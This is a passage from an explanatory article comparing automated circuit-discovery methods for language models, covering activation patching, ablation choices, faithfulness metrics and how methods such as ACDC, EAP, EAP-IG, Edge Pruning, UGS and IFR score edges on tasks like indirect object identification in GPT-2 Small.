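# Which circuit discovery methods perform best? Comparisons on shared benchmarks and how stable the rankings are

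## What is a circuit, and how is one tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output, component by component. In language models, much of this work involves searching for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a particular behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers found the early circuits by hand, through long series of experiments. Since 2023, several groups have published algorithms that automate the search, but different algorithms often return different circuits for the same behaviour. To judge which algorithm is better, researchers need some agreement on what a circuit is supposed to do, and so far they only partly agree.

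### The model as a graph

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

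*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each of these components takes a linear projection of the vector as input and adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

A component's input is a sum with one term for each earlier component, so each term can be treated as a separate connection. A head in layer 9 then has a direct connection to a head in layer 2, regardless of what lies between them. These connections are the edges of a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks. Every node has an edge to every node downstream of it. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads that interpretability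 researchers still use as their standard test model. A circuit is a subgraph that runs from the input to the output.

### A sentence about Mary and John

The most studied behaviour in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI). The correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts from 15 templates and traced how GPT-2 Small completes them.

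They measured the model's performance by the logit difference. In its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 Small's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

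The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Their output reaches a second group, which turns the attention of a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes negative name movers, which push against the right answer, and backup name movers, which do little unless the regular name movers are disabled, when they take over the copying.

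### One activation patch, step by step

Activation patching is the basic experiment for finding and testing circuits. Researchers replace one activation (the output of one component) with its value on another input and measure how the model's output changes. The logits below are invented.

1. Clean run. The model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". It gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" 11, so the logit difference is 4.
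2. Counterfactual run. The model processes a changed version of the prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", which should end in "John". Now "Mary" gets 11 and "John" 15. The logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", is −4. The experimenter stores every component's output.
3. Patched run. The model processes the clean prompt again, but at one attention head the experimenter discards the output and inserts the stored one from step 2. All later components compute as usual on the altered stream. "Mary" comes out at 14 and "John" at 12, a difference of 2.

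The swap moved the logit difference by 2 of the 8 points that separate the two prompts, or 25%. Repeating step 3 for every head shows which heads matter. Patching an edge is more precise because only one downstream component receives the swapped value, while all others receive the original. Edge activation patching (EActP) does this for each edge in turn. Even for a small model, testing 32,491 edges takes a great many runs, so most discovery methods approximate the result.

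The result depends heavily on the counterfactual input. Both prompts above are in English, contain the same two names and call for a name at the end. A component that handles only these shared features has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. The patch finds components that depend on *which* name repeats. Hanna and colleagues instead replaced the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, so their counterfactual removes the answer instead of reversing it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), think the counterfactual largely defines the task, and they set the same prompt pairs for every submitted method.

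The result of a patch can also depend on its direction. The patch above puts counterfactual values into a clean run to find which components break the behaviour. One can also put clean values into a counterfactual run to find which components restore it. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the second version in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, as does *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of the technique for non-experts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain why the results can differ. If a behaviour needs both component A *and* component B, breaking either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing. If A *or* B is enough, restoring either one restores the behaviour, but breaking only one does nothing.

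The backup name movers are an OR gate of this kind in a real model. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. So patching components one at a time can miss those that work jointly. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this for an idealised family of cubic interactions with affine connections (linear plus a constant). Patching a single site cannot detect 30.0% of the family's dimensions when two sites interact, and 71.4% when five do.

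### What to put in place of a component

Researchers test a whole circuit by disabling everything outside it, a step called ablation. Every point in the network must still have a value, so they have to choose a replacement, and four choices are common.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | How does the model do if this component adds nothing at all? |
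| Mean | The component's average output over a set of prompts | What does the model lose when this output stops varying from prompt to prompt? |
| Counterfactual | The component's output on the paired counterfactual input | How far does the behaviour depend on what differs between the two prompts? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on the task | How well could the model do with no information about the prompt from this component? |

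Zero is the simplest replacement for a component's output, but the hardest to justify. Later components may rely on the average of that output as a fixed offset, which zeroing removes, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they did this. They switched to replacing the output with its mean over prompts that contain three unrelated names. This mean keeps the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name.

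That difference changes what counts as the circuit. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include the components that determine that a name should come next, whereas mean ablation already supplies that information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show the effect in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler, so its algorithm is fully known. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing that edge's value with its value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros removes the position information. As a result, the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation.

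Li and Janson (2024) introduce optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They argue that a replacement value can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a head patched from the other prompt withholds "Mary" and also favours "John". To keep spoofing small, they use gradient descent to search for the constant a* that minimises the ablated model's expected loss, measured against the full model's predictions. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do better than the best constant, because the loss from a random replacement is an average over constants. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the median component's optimal-ablation loss was 11.1% of its zero-ablation loss and 33.0% of its mean-ablation loss. Li and Janson conclude that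 spoofing causes most of the damage in the older measurements.

A reasonable argument for counterfactual ablation is that it uses values the component produces on some real input, whereas a constant tuned to the task may be a value the component never produces. Mueller and colleagues cite this argument and use counterfactual ablation for their benchmark's evaluations.

### Measuring the change in the output

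The logit difference looks at two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The main alternative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole output distribution. If P is the full model's distribution over next tokens and Q is the ablated model's, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

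The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, "John" 0.2 and all other tokens together 0.2, while a circuit gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. "Mary" is three times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same (log 3, about 1.1) and the circuit is perfect by that measure. But the KL divergence is about 0.33, treating the other tokens as a single outcome, because the combined probability of the two names falls from 0.8 in the model to 0.4 in the circuit.

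Whether that loss matters depends on what one wants to explain. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add to it roughly linearly and anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. They also warn that a patch may increase it just by damaging the model in a way that lowers the wrong name's logit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used KL divergence for ACDC, their algorithm for removing edges one by one. KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model's output, so it also registers changes unrelated to the task.

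### The faithfulness ratio

A circuit is faithful if the model still shows the behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Hanna and colleagues spell out the test for counterfactual ablation. The model runs on the clean prompt, and each node v receives the sum

Σ [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ]

over all earlier nodes u. Here i is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, z(u) is the output of u in the current run, and z′(u) is its stored output from the counterfactual run. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary clean run. With none, it is the counterfactual run.

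Those two extremes set the scale. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

f = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) ),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the empty circuit, with everything ablated. In the invented example m(N) is 4 and m(∅) is −4. A circuit that reaches a logit difference of 2.4 scores (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8, so it recovers 80% of the gap.

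Suppose a second circuit contains the name movers but omits the negative name movers. Nothing in it lowers the logit of the right answer, so the logit difference rises to 4.8 and f = 8.8 / 8 = 1.1. Scores above 1 also occur in practice. When Miller and colleagues retested the hand-found IOI circuit by ablating edges at the token positions its discoverers had specified, the circuit's logit difference on the median prompt was well over 100% of the full model's. The original test, which ablated nodes, had given 87%.

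A score of 1.1 is better than 1.0 if the aim is to find the components that help with the task. If the aim is to explain what the model does, the extra 0.1 is an error, because the circuit omits something that the model has. MIB uses a separate metric for each aim, CPR for the first and CMD for the second.

Even a perfect f would not prove that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to do the task. Each is faithful on its own but leaves out the other. Their own circuit was also incomplete by this standard. When they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the two logit differences differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original value, for some sets of heads.

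### From ranking circuits to ranking methods

If the prompts, ablation and metric are fixed, f can be used to compare two circuits of the same size. Comparing two discovery methods is harder because each method can produce many circuits. Most methods score every edge and let the user choose a cutoff, and ACDC has a threshold that serves the same purpose. Each setting yields a different circuit. The comparison also has to take size into account, because the whole model scores f = 1 without explaining anything.

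If method A reaches f = 0.70 with 1% of the edges and 0.85 with 10%, while method B reaches 0.50 and 0.98 at the same sizes, A is better for small circuits and B for large ones. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 80% of performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%, but there is no agreed way to weigh size against faithfulness. MIB measures f at many sizes and combines the results, which avoids choosing a single size.

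Researchers have scored methods in three ways. One is overlap with a circuit that people found by hand. Conmy and colleagues count how many of the reference circuit's edges a method finds and how many other edges it wrongly includes. This score is only as reliable as the reference, and hand-found circuits have gaps. Wang and colleagues did not investigate the MLP blocks, although disabling all of them after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. A method can also find a valid circuit that differs from the reference. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task in five models and got circuits with different structures that did the same computation. Conversely, Hanna and colleagues found two methods whose circuits both overlapped well with the reference but differed in faithfulness.

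Preserved behaviour, meaning faithfulness across a range of sizes, can be measured without a reference circuit, on any model one has enough compute to run. The result depends on every choice described above, and some of these are easy to overlook. For example, Makou and colleagues report that keeping all the outgoing edges of each selected node, when the method had picked only some, inflated a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

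The remaining option is to train a model to use a circuit specified in advance, so that the correct edges are known. Mueller and colleagues did this for IOI. They report AUROC, the chance that a method scores a true circuit edge above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This comes closest to checking a method's answer against the correct one, but a method that does well on this model may not do as well on a model trained without a specified circuit.

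## How does each method decide which connections matter?

Patching every edge in turn is slow, so most discovery methods avoid it. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. Learned masks put an adjustable switch on each edge and train all the switches together. Information flow routes compares the vectors that components pass to one another, without changing the model. Each method, including exact patching, can misjudge edges in a different way.

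### Exact patching, one edge at a time

Exact edge activation patching (EActP) gives an edge e the score

m(x) − m(x with e set to e′),

where m is the logit difference, x is the clean prompt and e′ is the value on that edge when the model processes the counterfactual prompt. A positive score means that the edge supports the behaviour. The experimenter averages the score over many prompt pairs and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

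Edge activation patching (EActP) needs a separate forward pass (one full run of the model from input to output) to score each edge. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if the three inputs of each attention head are counted separately. These are the query and the key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues left out every run that would have taken more than a week. Of their four pretrained language models, they have EActP results only for the two smallest, GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, and they used fewer prompts for these than for the other methods.

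### ACDC: removing edges in sequence

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC also patches edges one by one, but it never restores an edge it has removed.

1. Start with the full model G as the candidate circuit H, and store every component's output on the counterfactual prompts.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time.
3. Replace the edge's value with the stored counterfactual value and compute the output again. All edges removed earlier keep their counterfactual values.
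4. Remove the edge for good if D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ, where D is the KL divergence from the full model's output and τ is a threshold that the user sets. Otherwise put the edge back.

The circuit is whatever connections remain at the end. The threshold τ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase, so small increases can add up. With τ = 0.05, a hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.04 would all be allowed, and together they would raise it by 4.

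The algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of forward passes is proportional to the number of edges, as with exact patching. (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the computation as exponential in the number of nodes, but this does not match the published algorithm.) The tests have to run in sequence because each one depends on earlier decisions, whereas exact patching can test many edges in parallel. Producing circuits of ten sizes takes ten runs, one for each threshold.

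Bhaskar and colleagues timed ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 Small using one H100 GPU. It took 5.2 hours with 200 examples and 11.3 hours with 400. Other reports usually give 8 minutes for 50 IOI examples. The different number of examples can't fully explain the gap, so claims that a method is "100 times faster than ACDC" depend on which ACDC run is the baseline.

The result of a greedy search also depends on its order. Conmy and colleagues normally went through the heads of a layer from highest number to lowest. On an induction task, where the model continues a sequence it has seen before ("Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" should continue with "ley"), they got better results in the opposite order. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary labels, so this improvement is an artifact of the search. The metric also affects the search. When they replaced KL divergence with logit difference in an early version,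 the circuit's logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run. The search was steadier with KL divergence, but it kept the negative name movers, the heads that push against the right answer, only at very small thresholds.

### Attribution patching: one gradient for many edges

A gradient gives the slope of the metric: how fast m changes when an activation changes slightly. Training software computes the gradients for all activations at once in a backward pass, which runs through the network from output to input. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, multiplies this slope by the size of the swap to estimate what a patch would do. Syed and colleagues applied the idea to edges. Their edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from u to v as

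(z(u) − z′(u)) · ∂m/∂(input of v),

where z(u) and z′(u) are the outputs of u on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and the gradient comes from the clean run. Both factors are vectors, and the dot product turns them into one number. (Syed and colleagues then take its absolute value.)

The gradient at the input of v is used to score every edge that ends there. This works because the input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a small change to any one of them has the same effect as an equal change to the sum. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore provide all the values needed to compute the 32,491 scores by multiplication. Bhaskar and colleagues found that EAP took 21 seconds on 200 examples, while ACDC took 5.2 hours on the same examples.

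An older method does almost the same for nodes. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) began in 2019 as a way to shrink models by deleting attention heads. Conmy and colleagues adapted it for circuit discovery by extending it to other components and to counterfactual values. It scores a component C as the average over prompts of

| (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂m/∂C(x) |,

which is attribution patching with an absolute value around it, and then normalises the scores within each layer. The user keeps the k highest-scoring components. All edges between two kept components count as part of the circuit, so HISP cannot drop a useless connection between two useful heads.

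The estimate is exact only if m changes linearly between the two activation values, and in real networks it often doesn't. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact patching effects on a docstring task, in which a small four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line had a slope of 0.531, so EAP typically estimated effects at about twice their true size.

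EAP fails when KL divergence is the metric. The divergence is at its minimum at the clean input, where its slope is zero in every direction, so every edge gets a score of zero. EAP therefore needs a metric such as the logit difference.

### When the gradient is flat

The same thing can happen to a single edge under any metric. Suppose an edge carries one number z, and the logit difference depends on it as

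m(z) = 4z − z².

On the clean prompt z = 2, so m = 4. On the counterfactual prompt z′ = 0, so m = 0. The exact patching effect is 4, and the whole behaviour depends on this edge. But the slope of m = 4z − z² is 4 − 2z, which is zero at z = 2. EAP therefore estimates the effect as (2 − 0) × 0 = 0 and ranks the edge with those that have no effect.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this by borrowing integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each input contributes to a network's output. EAP-IG measures the slope at several points between the counterfactual and the clean value and uses the average. With five points, the calculation is:

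| Step | z | Slope (4 − 2z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The average slope is 1.6, so the score is 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, reasonably close to 4. With Z steps, the score on this curve is 4 − 4/Z, so a hundred steps give 3.96. A single step gives 0, because the only point is then the clean input and EAP-IG is the same as EAP.

If we swap the two prompts, so that z is 0 on the clean one and 2 on the counterfactual, EAP overestimates the size of the effect instead. The exact effect is now −4, but the slope at the clean value is 4, so EAP gives (0 − 2) × 4 = −8, twice the true size. Five steps of EAP-IG give −4.8. Syed and colleagues found curves of this second kind when they examined the edges that EAP overestimated most.

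EAP-IG also makes KL divergence usable, since the slope is generally not zero at the intermediate points.

### Interpolating inputs or activations

"Between the two values" has a clear meaning for a single variable, but it can be defined in two ways in a network with many layers, and MIB tests both.

EAP-IG-inputs, the version by Hanna and colleagues, interpolates only the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. If the prompts differ in one name, the model processes a vector one fifth of the way from "Sally" to "John", then two fifths, and so on. These blends correspond to no actual word. All later activations are whatever the network computes from them. The score is

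(z(u) − z′(u)) · (1/Z) · Σ ∂m/∂(input of v),

where the sum runs over the Z blended inputs. One backward pass per blend gives the gradients for every node, so the cost is Z steps whatever the depth of the model. Both Hanna and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues use Z = 5.

EAP-IG-activations interpolates the internal activations. The experimenter sets them to a point on the straight line between their counterfactual and clean values, runs the rest of the network, and takes the gradient there. The experimenter must do this separately for each layer, so Z interpolation steps become Z × L steps for a model with L layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so five-step interpolation takes 60 steps instead of 5.

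The extra work has a theoretical justification. If only one activation changes, and it moves in a straight line, the fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that the average slope times the distance approaches the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. The table above shows an example. EAP-IG-inputs has no such guarantee for a single edge, because all activations move at once and rarely in straight lines. Its scores may not approach those of exact patching, however many steps are used. Whether that is a disadvantage depends on how well exact patching scores predict a good circuit, and it isn't obvious that they predict it well.

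### Scoring nodes instead of edges

Node attribution patching (NAP) replaces the gradient at the receiving component's input with the gradient at the sending component's own output:

(z(u) − z′(u)) · ∂m/∂z(u).

NAP combines the effects through all of node u's outgoing edges into one score, so it cannot keep one of those edges and drop another. It takes the same amount of compute as EAP, and NAP-IG adds integrated gradients as before.

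That makes its circuits large when size is counted in edges. An attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the query, key and value inputs of later heads, 12 to MLP blocks and one to the output. MIB's smallest circuits contain 0.1% of the edges, or 32, so one such head has almost 13 times as many edges as the limit allows. Mueller and colleagues therefore run NAP on neurons (single entries of a component's output vector) and count each neuron as a corresponding fraction of the component's edges. A node circuit can then be small, but every neuron in it still sends its value to all later components, including those where it isn't useful.

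### Learned masks

Mask methods look for the whole circuit at once. They give each edge a gate α between 0 and 1 and compute the input of a node v as

Σ [ α · z(u) + (1 − α) · z′(u) ].

This is the sum used to test a circuit's faithfulness, except that α can now take any value between "in the circuit" and "out of it". The model's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent changes only the gates, to minimise

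D(full model‖masked model) + λ · (number of edges kept).

The first term rewards gates that preserve the model's output, and the second charges for every edge. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit.

Gates trained this way tend to settle at intermediate values such as 0.4, which leave it unclear whether the edge belongs to the circuit. The usual remedy is to sample each gate from a distribution whose position is learned. The hard concrete distribution stretches a random number between 0 and 1 to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many samples are then exactly 0 or 1, while the others still provide a gradient.

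**Subnetwork Probing** is the oldest of these methods in the circuit literature. The 2021 version learned a mask over a model's weights and used a small classifier (the probe) to find out what linguistic information the subnetwork contained. Conmy and colleagues dropped the probe, trained on KL divergence and replaced masked activations with counterfactual ones. Their masks cover nodes, not edges, so like HISP, the method cannot distinguish among the connections between kept components. Each value of λ requires a new training run, and they used 32 values for one comparison.

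Optimisation can also find a circuit for a behaviour that the model does not have. Conmy and colleagues scrambled a trained model's weights so that it lost its behaviour, then used each method to search for a circuit that reproduced the original model's output. Subnetwork Probing partly succeeded with zero ablation, and less so with counterfactual values. A method that can do this may also report connections that the intact model does not use.

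**Edge Pruning**, by Bhaskar and colleagues, puts a gate on every edge. In place of a fixed λ, it sets a target t for the proportion of edges removed and adds the penalty

λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²,

where s is the current proportion. Training raises λ₁ and λ₂ whenever s lags behind, and t itself rises gradually from zero. With edge gates alone, the runs had trouble reaching small circuits. A second set of gates on the nodes helped, because closing one of these removes all of a component's outgoing edges together. At the end, a cutoff turns every gate into 0 or 1.

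The main drawback is memory use. In an ordinary transformer, all heads in a layer read the same running total of earlier outputs. With gates, each input has its own mixture of those outputs, so the software has to store them separately. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, 36 query, key and value inputs each need their own weighted sum of 144 vectors. A typical run on this model took 45 minutes on one GPU, while each run on CodeLlama-13B took about 35 hours on 32 H100s.

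Edge Pruning's speed relative to the faster methods improves as the dataset grows, because its number of training steps can stay the same. With 100,000 IOI examples, it took 51 minutes, while EAP took 3.4 hours. Its results also vary with the random starting point. Twelve runs on the same task gave circuits of similar size and faithfulness, but most pairs of circuits shared only 50 to 70% of their combined edges.

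**Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS)**, by Li and Janson, is the mask method among MIB's baselines. It keeps an estimated probability θ that each edge belongs to the circuit, and calculates w = θ(1 − θ), which is largest when θ is 0.5. In each training step it draws the gate as follows:

- with probability w, a random value between 0 and 1;
- with probability θ − w/2, exactly 1;
- with probability 1 − θ − w/2, exactly 0.

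An undecided edge with θ = 0.5 is fully open in 37.5% of draws, fully closed in 37.5% and partly open in 25%. At θ = 0.9, only 9% of draws are partly open. UGS updates θ using only the partly open draws. The slope of the loss, averaged over random points between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), equals the loss with the edge fully open minus the loss with it closed. UGS therefore estimates the exact effect of removing an edge, as integrated gradients does, but with the other edges randomly open or closed. The final θ is the edge's score.

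UGS can also learn the constant replacement values along with the gates, so it works with optimal ablation. ACDC and EAP cannot do this directly, because the best values depend on which other edges are missing and would have to be retuned for every candidate circuit. Mueller and colleagues did not have enough memory to run UGS on their larger models, even with an 80-gigabyte GPU and one example at a time.

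### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid interventions altogether. They start from the fact that each vector in the residual stream is a sum, y = z₁ + … + zₙ, and ask how much of y comes from each term. A term's proximity to the sum is

max( ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0 ),

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Its importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all terms, so the importances at each node add up to 1.

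If three components write (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), their sum is (3, 1), with length 4. The first vector is at distance 1 from the sum, so its proximity is 4 − 1 = 3. The second is at distance 2 and has proximity 2. The third is at distance 5, which would give −1, so the formula sets its proximity to 0. The importances are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The third component has zero importance because it points in the opposite direction, even though the sum would have been (4, 1) without it.

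To build a circuit, the algorithm starts at the final vector of the last token, keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, and repeats this at each node it reaches. All the importance values come from one forward pass. Ferrando and Voita report that the algorithm takes 5 seconds on 50 IOI examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

IFR is the only method here that needs no counterfactual prompt. Its inventors consider this more than a convenience, and they illustrate why with the greater-than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The standard counterfactual changes the first year to one ending in 01. That prompt still calls for a number greater than 01, and the heads that compare numbers stayed important in it. They became less important when the year ended in 00. A patching experiment could therefore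 identify or miss these heads depending on one digit in the counterfactual.

However, IFR measures what contributes to a prediction in general, not what a task depends on. On IOI, its routes included several heads that were active for nearly every prompt but absent from the hand-found circuit. Ferrando and Voita removed these heads by subtracting the results for contrasting prompts, which reintroduces the counterfactual. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used IFR alongside patching, also describes IFR's circuits as larger and more generic.

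Mueller and colleagues adapted this method for MIB. The original graph has a node for each token's vector at each layer, but they apply the formula to MIB's graph of heads and MLP blocks. Here y is the input of the receiving component and z is the output of the sending one.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to build a circuit of n edges from edge scores is to take the n highest-scoring edges, but this can leave fragments with no path to the output. A greedy search instead starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits with the greedy search, and then deleted all nodes left without inputs or outputs. Mueller and colleagues take the top n edges for every method except IFR. An IFR score is an edge's share of one node's input, so a single ranking of all edges would treat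 0.4 at a node with three inputs as equal to 0.4 at a node with a hundred, though the two aren't comparable.

Ranking edges by signed score favours those that help the model give the right answer, while ranking by absolute value also includes those that work against that answer.

### Why exact patching need not win

Exact patching (EActP) does not necessarily find better circuits than EAP, even though EAP only approximates it. EActP scores each edge by removing it from an otherwise intact model, but a circuit of 1% of the edges has to work with the other 99% removed. Mueller and colleagues point out that the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of many at once.

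An OR gate shows how far apart the two can be. Conmy and colleagues built one into a toy transformer, with the output

m = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y).

Two heads supply x and y. Both are 1 on the clean input and 0 when ablated, and either one is enough to keep m at 1. The methods treat them very differently:

- Exact patching gives x and y a score of zero each, but a circuit without either has m = 0.
- EAP and HISP also give zero, because the function is flat at x = y = 1.
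- ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first, since nothing changes. The other edge is now indispensable, so ACDC keeps it. The circuit works but leaves out half of the mechanism.
- Subnetwork Probing also kept one of the two heads, plus several unnecessary nodes. A sparsity penalty makes this likely, because the second head adds cost and no benefit.
- EAP-IG-inputs can find both. If x and y rise together from 0 to 1 in five steps, the slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so each edge scores 0.4.

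In the last case, the approximation gives the more useful answer because, unlike exact patching, it moves all activations together. This toy calculation does not show how often such gates determine the outcome in a language model, though the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small suggest that they are not rare.

Methods that evaluate edges jointly should have an advantage here, as Bhaskar and colleagues argue for Edge Pruning. Hanna and colleagues likewise expect that ACDC may be more accurate than methods that score edges independently. But a joint search has to choose among an enormous number of possible circuits, and it can end in a poor one if ACDC tests edges in an unlucky order or a mask has unlucky starting values. UGS, which is also a joint method, did not rank first in MIB.

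Syed and colleagues recommend combining methods by running EAP first to discard most edges, then ACDC on the remainder. Later work has tried ensembles, scores for whole paths, and RelP, which changes the rule for passing gradients backwards. All the methods above start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges. The trained agent can then find circuits for behaviours that were not in its training, without a new search.

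In the table, Z is the number of interpolation steps and L the number of layers. Costs are per batch of prompts.

| Method | What it computes | Cost | Counterfactual input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EActP | Exact effect of patching each edge in the intact model | One forward pass per edge | Yes, or another replacement value |
| ACDC | Rise in KL divergence when an edge joins those already removed | One forward pass per edge, in sequence, for each threshold | Yes, or zeros |
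| HISP | Absolute size of activation difference times gradient, per component | Two forward passes, one backward | Yes, or zeros |
| EAP | Activation difference times gradient, per edge | Two forward passes, one backward | Yes, or a mean or learned constant |
| EAP-IG-inputs | As EAP, with gradients averaged over blended embeddings | About Z forward and backward passes | Yes |
| EAP-IG-activations | As EAP, with gradients averaged over blended activations | About Z × L forward and backward passes | Yes |
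| NAP | Activation difference times gradient, per neuron | As EAP | Yes |
| Subnetwork Probing | Trained gates on nodes | One training run for each λ | Yes, or zeros |
| Edge Pruning | Trained gates on edges and nodes | One training run for each target size; high memory use | Yes, or zeros |
| UGS | Trained probability that each edge belongs to the circuit | One training run; high memory use | Yes, or learned constants |
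| IFR | Share of each node's input that comes from each earlier component | One forward pass | No |

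## Which methods best recovered circuits that people had found by hand?

The first comparisons of discovery methods, in 2023, measured how closely each method's circuits matched ones people had found by hand. Only a few hand-found circuits existed, so almost everyone tested on the same three language tasks. ACDC performed best in the first comparison and EAP in the second. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues showed that a circuit can closely match the hand-found one and still fail to do the task.

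### Building the answer key

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing and HISP on five tasks with known circuits. The three language tasks were IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 Small, and docstring completion in a four-layer model. The other two tasks used tiny transformers built by a compiler called Tracr, so their circuits are known from the source program. One computes the proportion of "x" characters, and the other reverses a list.

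The test needed an answer key listing individual edges, but the people who found the language circuits had mostly described groups of heads with arrows between the groups, so Conmy and colleagues had to improvise some of the detail. For IOI, they connected every head in one group to every head in the next and added the connections between these heads and the MLP blocks, which came to 1,041 edges. For greater-than, they left out many connections into the middle-layer heads, because these alone would have made up more than half of the circuit, and the resulting key has 262 edges. The docstring key has 37 of the model's 1,377 edges.

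Each returned circuit then gets two scores. The true positive rate is the share of the key's edges that the circuit contains, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it includes. Suppose a docstring circuit has 50 edges, 30 of them in the key. Its true positive rate is 30/37, or 81%, and its false positive rate is 20/1,340, or 1.5%. Lowering ACDC's threshold keeps more edges, so both rates tend to rise. Plotting one rate against the other over a range of thresholds gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The experimenters produced the curve for Subnetwork Probing by varying the sparsity penalty, and for HISP by varying the number of components kept.

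A sweep yields a limited number of circuits, so the AUC depends on how the experimenter joins the points. Conmy and colleagues did this pessimistically, giving a method no credit for circuits between two points it had actually reached. If a method finds just one circuit besides the empty and the full one, with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the pessimistic area is 0.54, while straight lines would give 0.75. Guessing would therefore score somewhat below 0.5 in their results.

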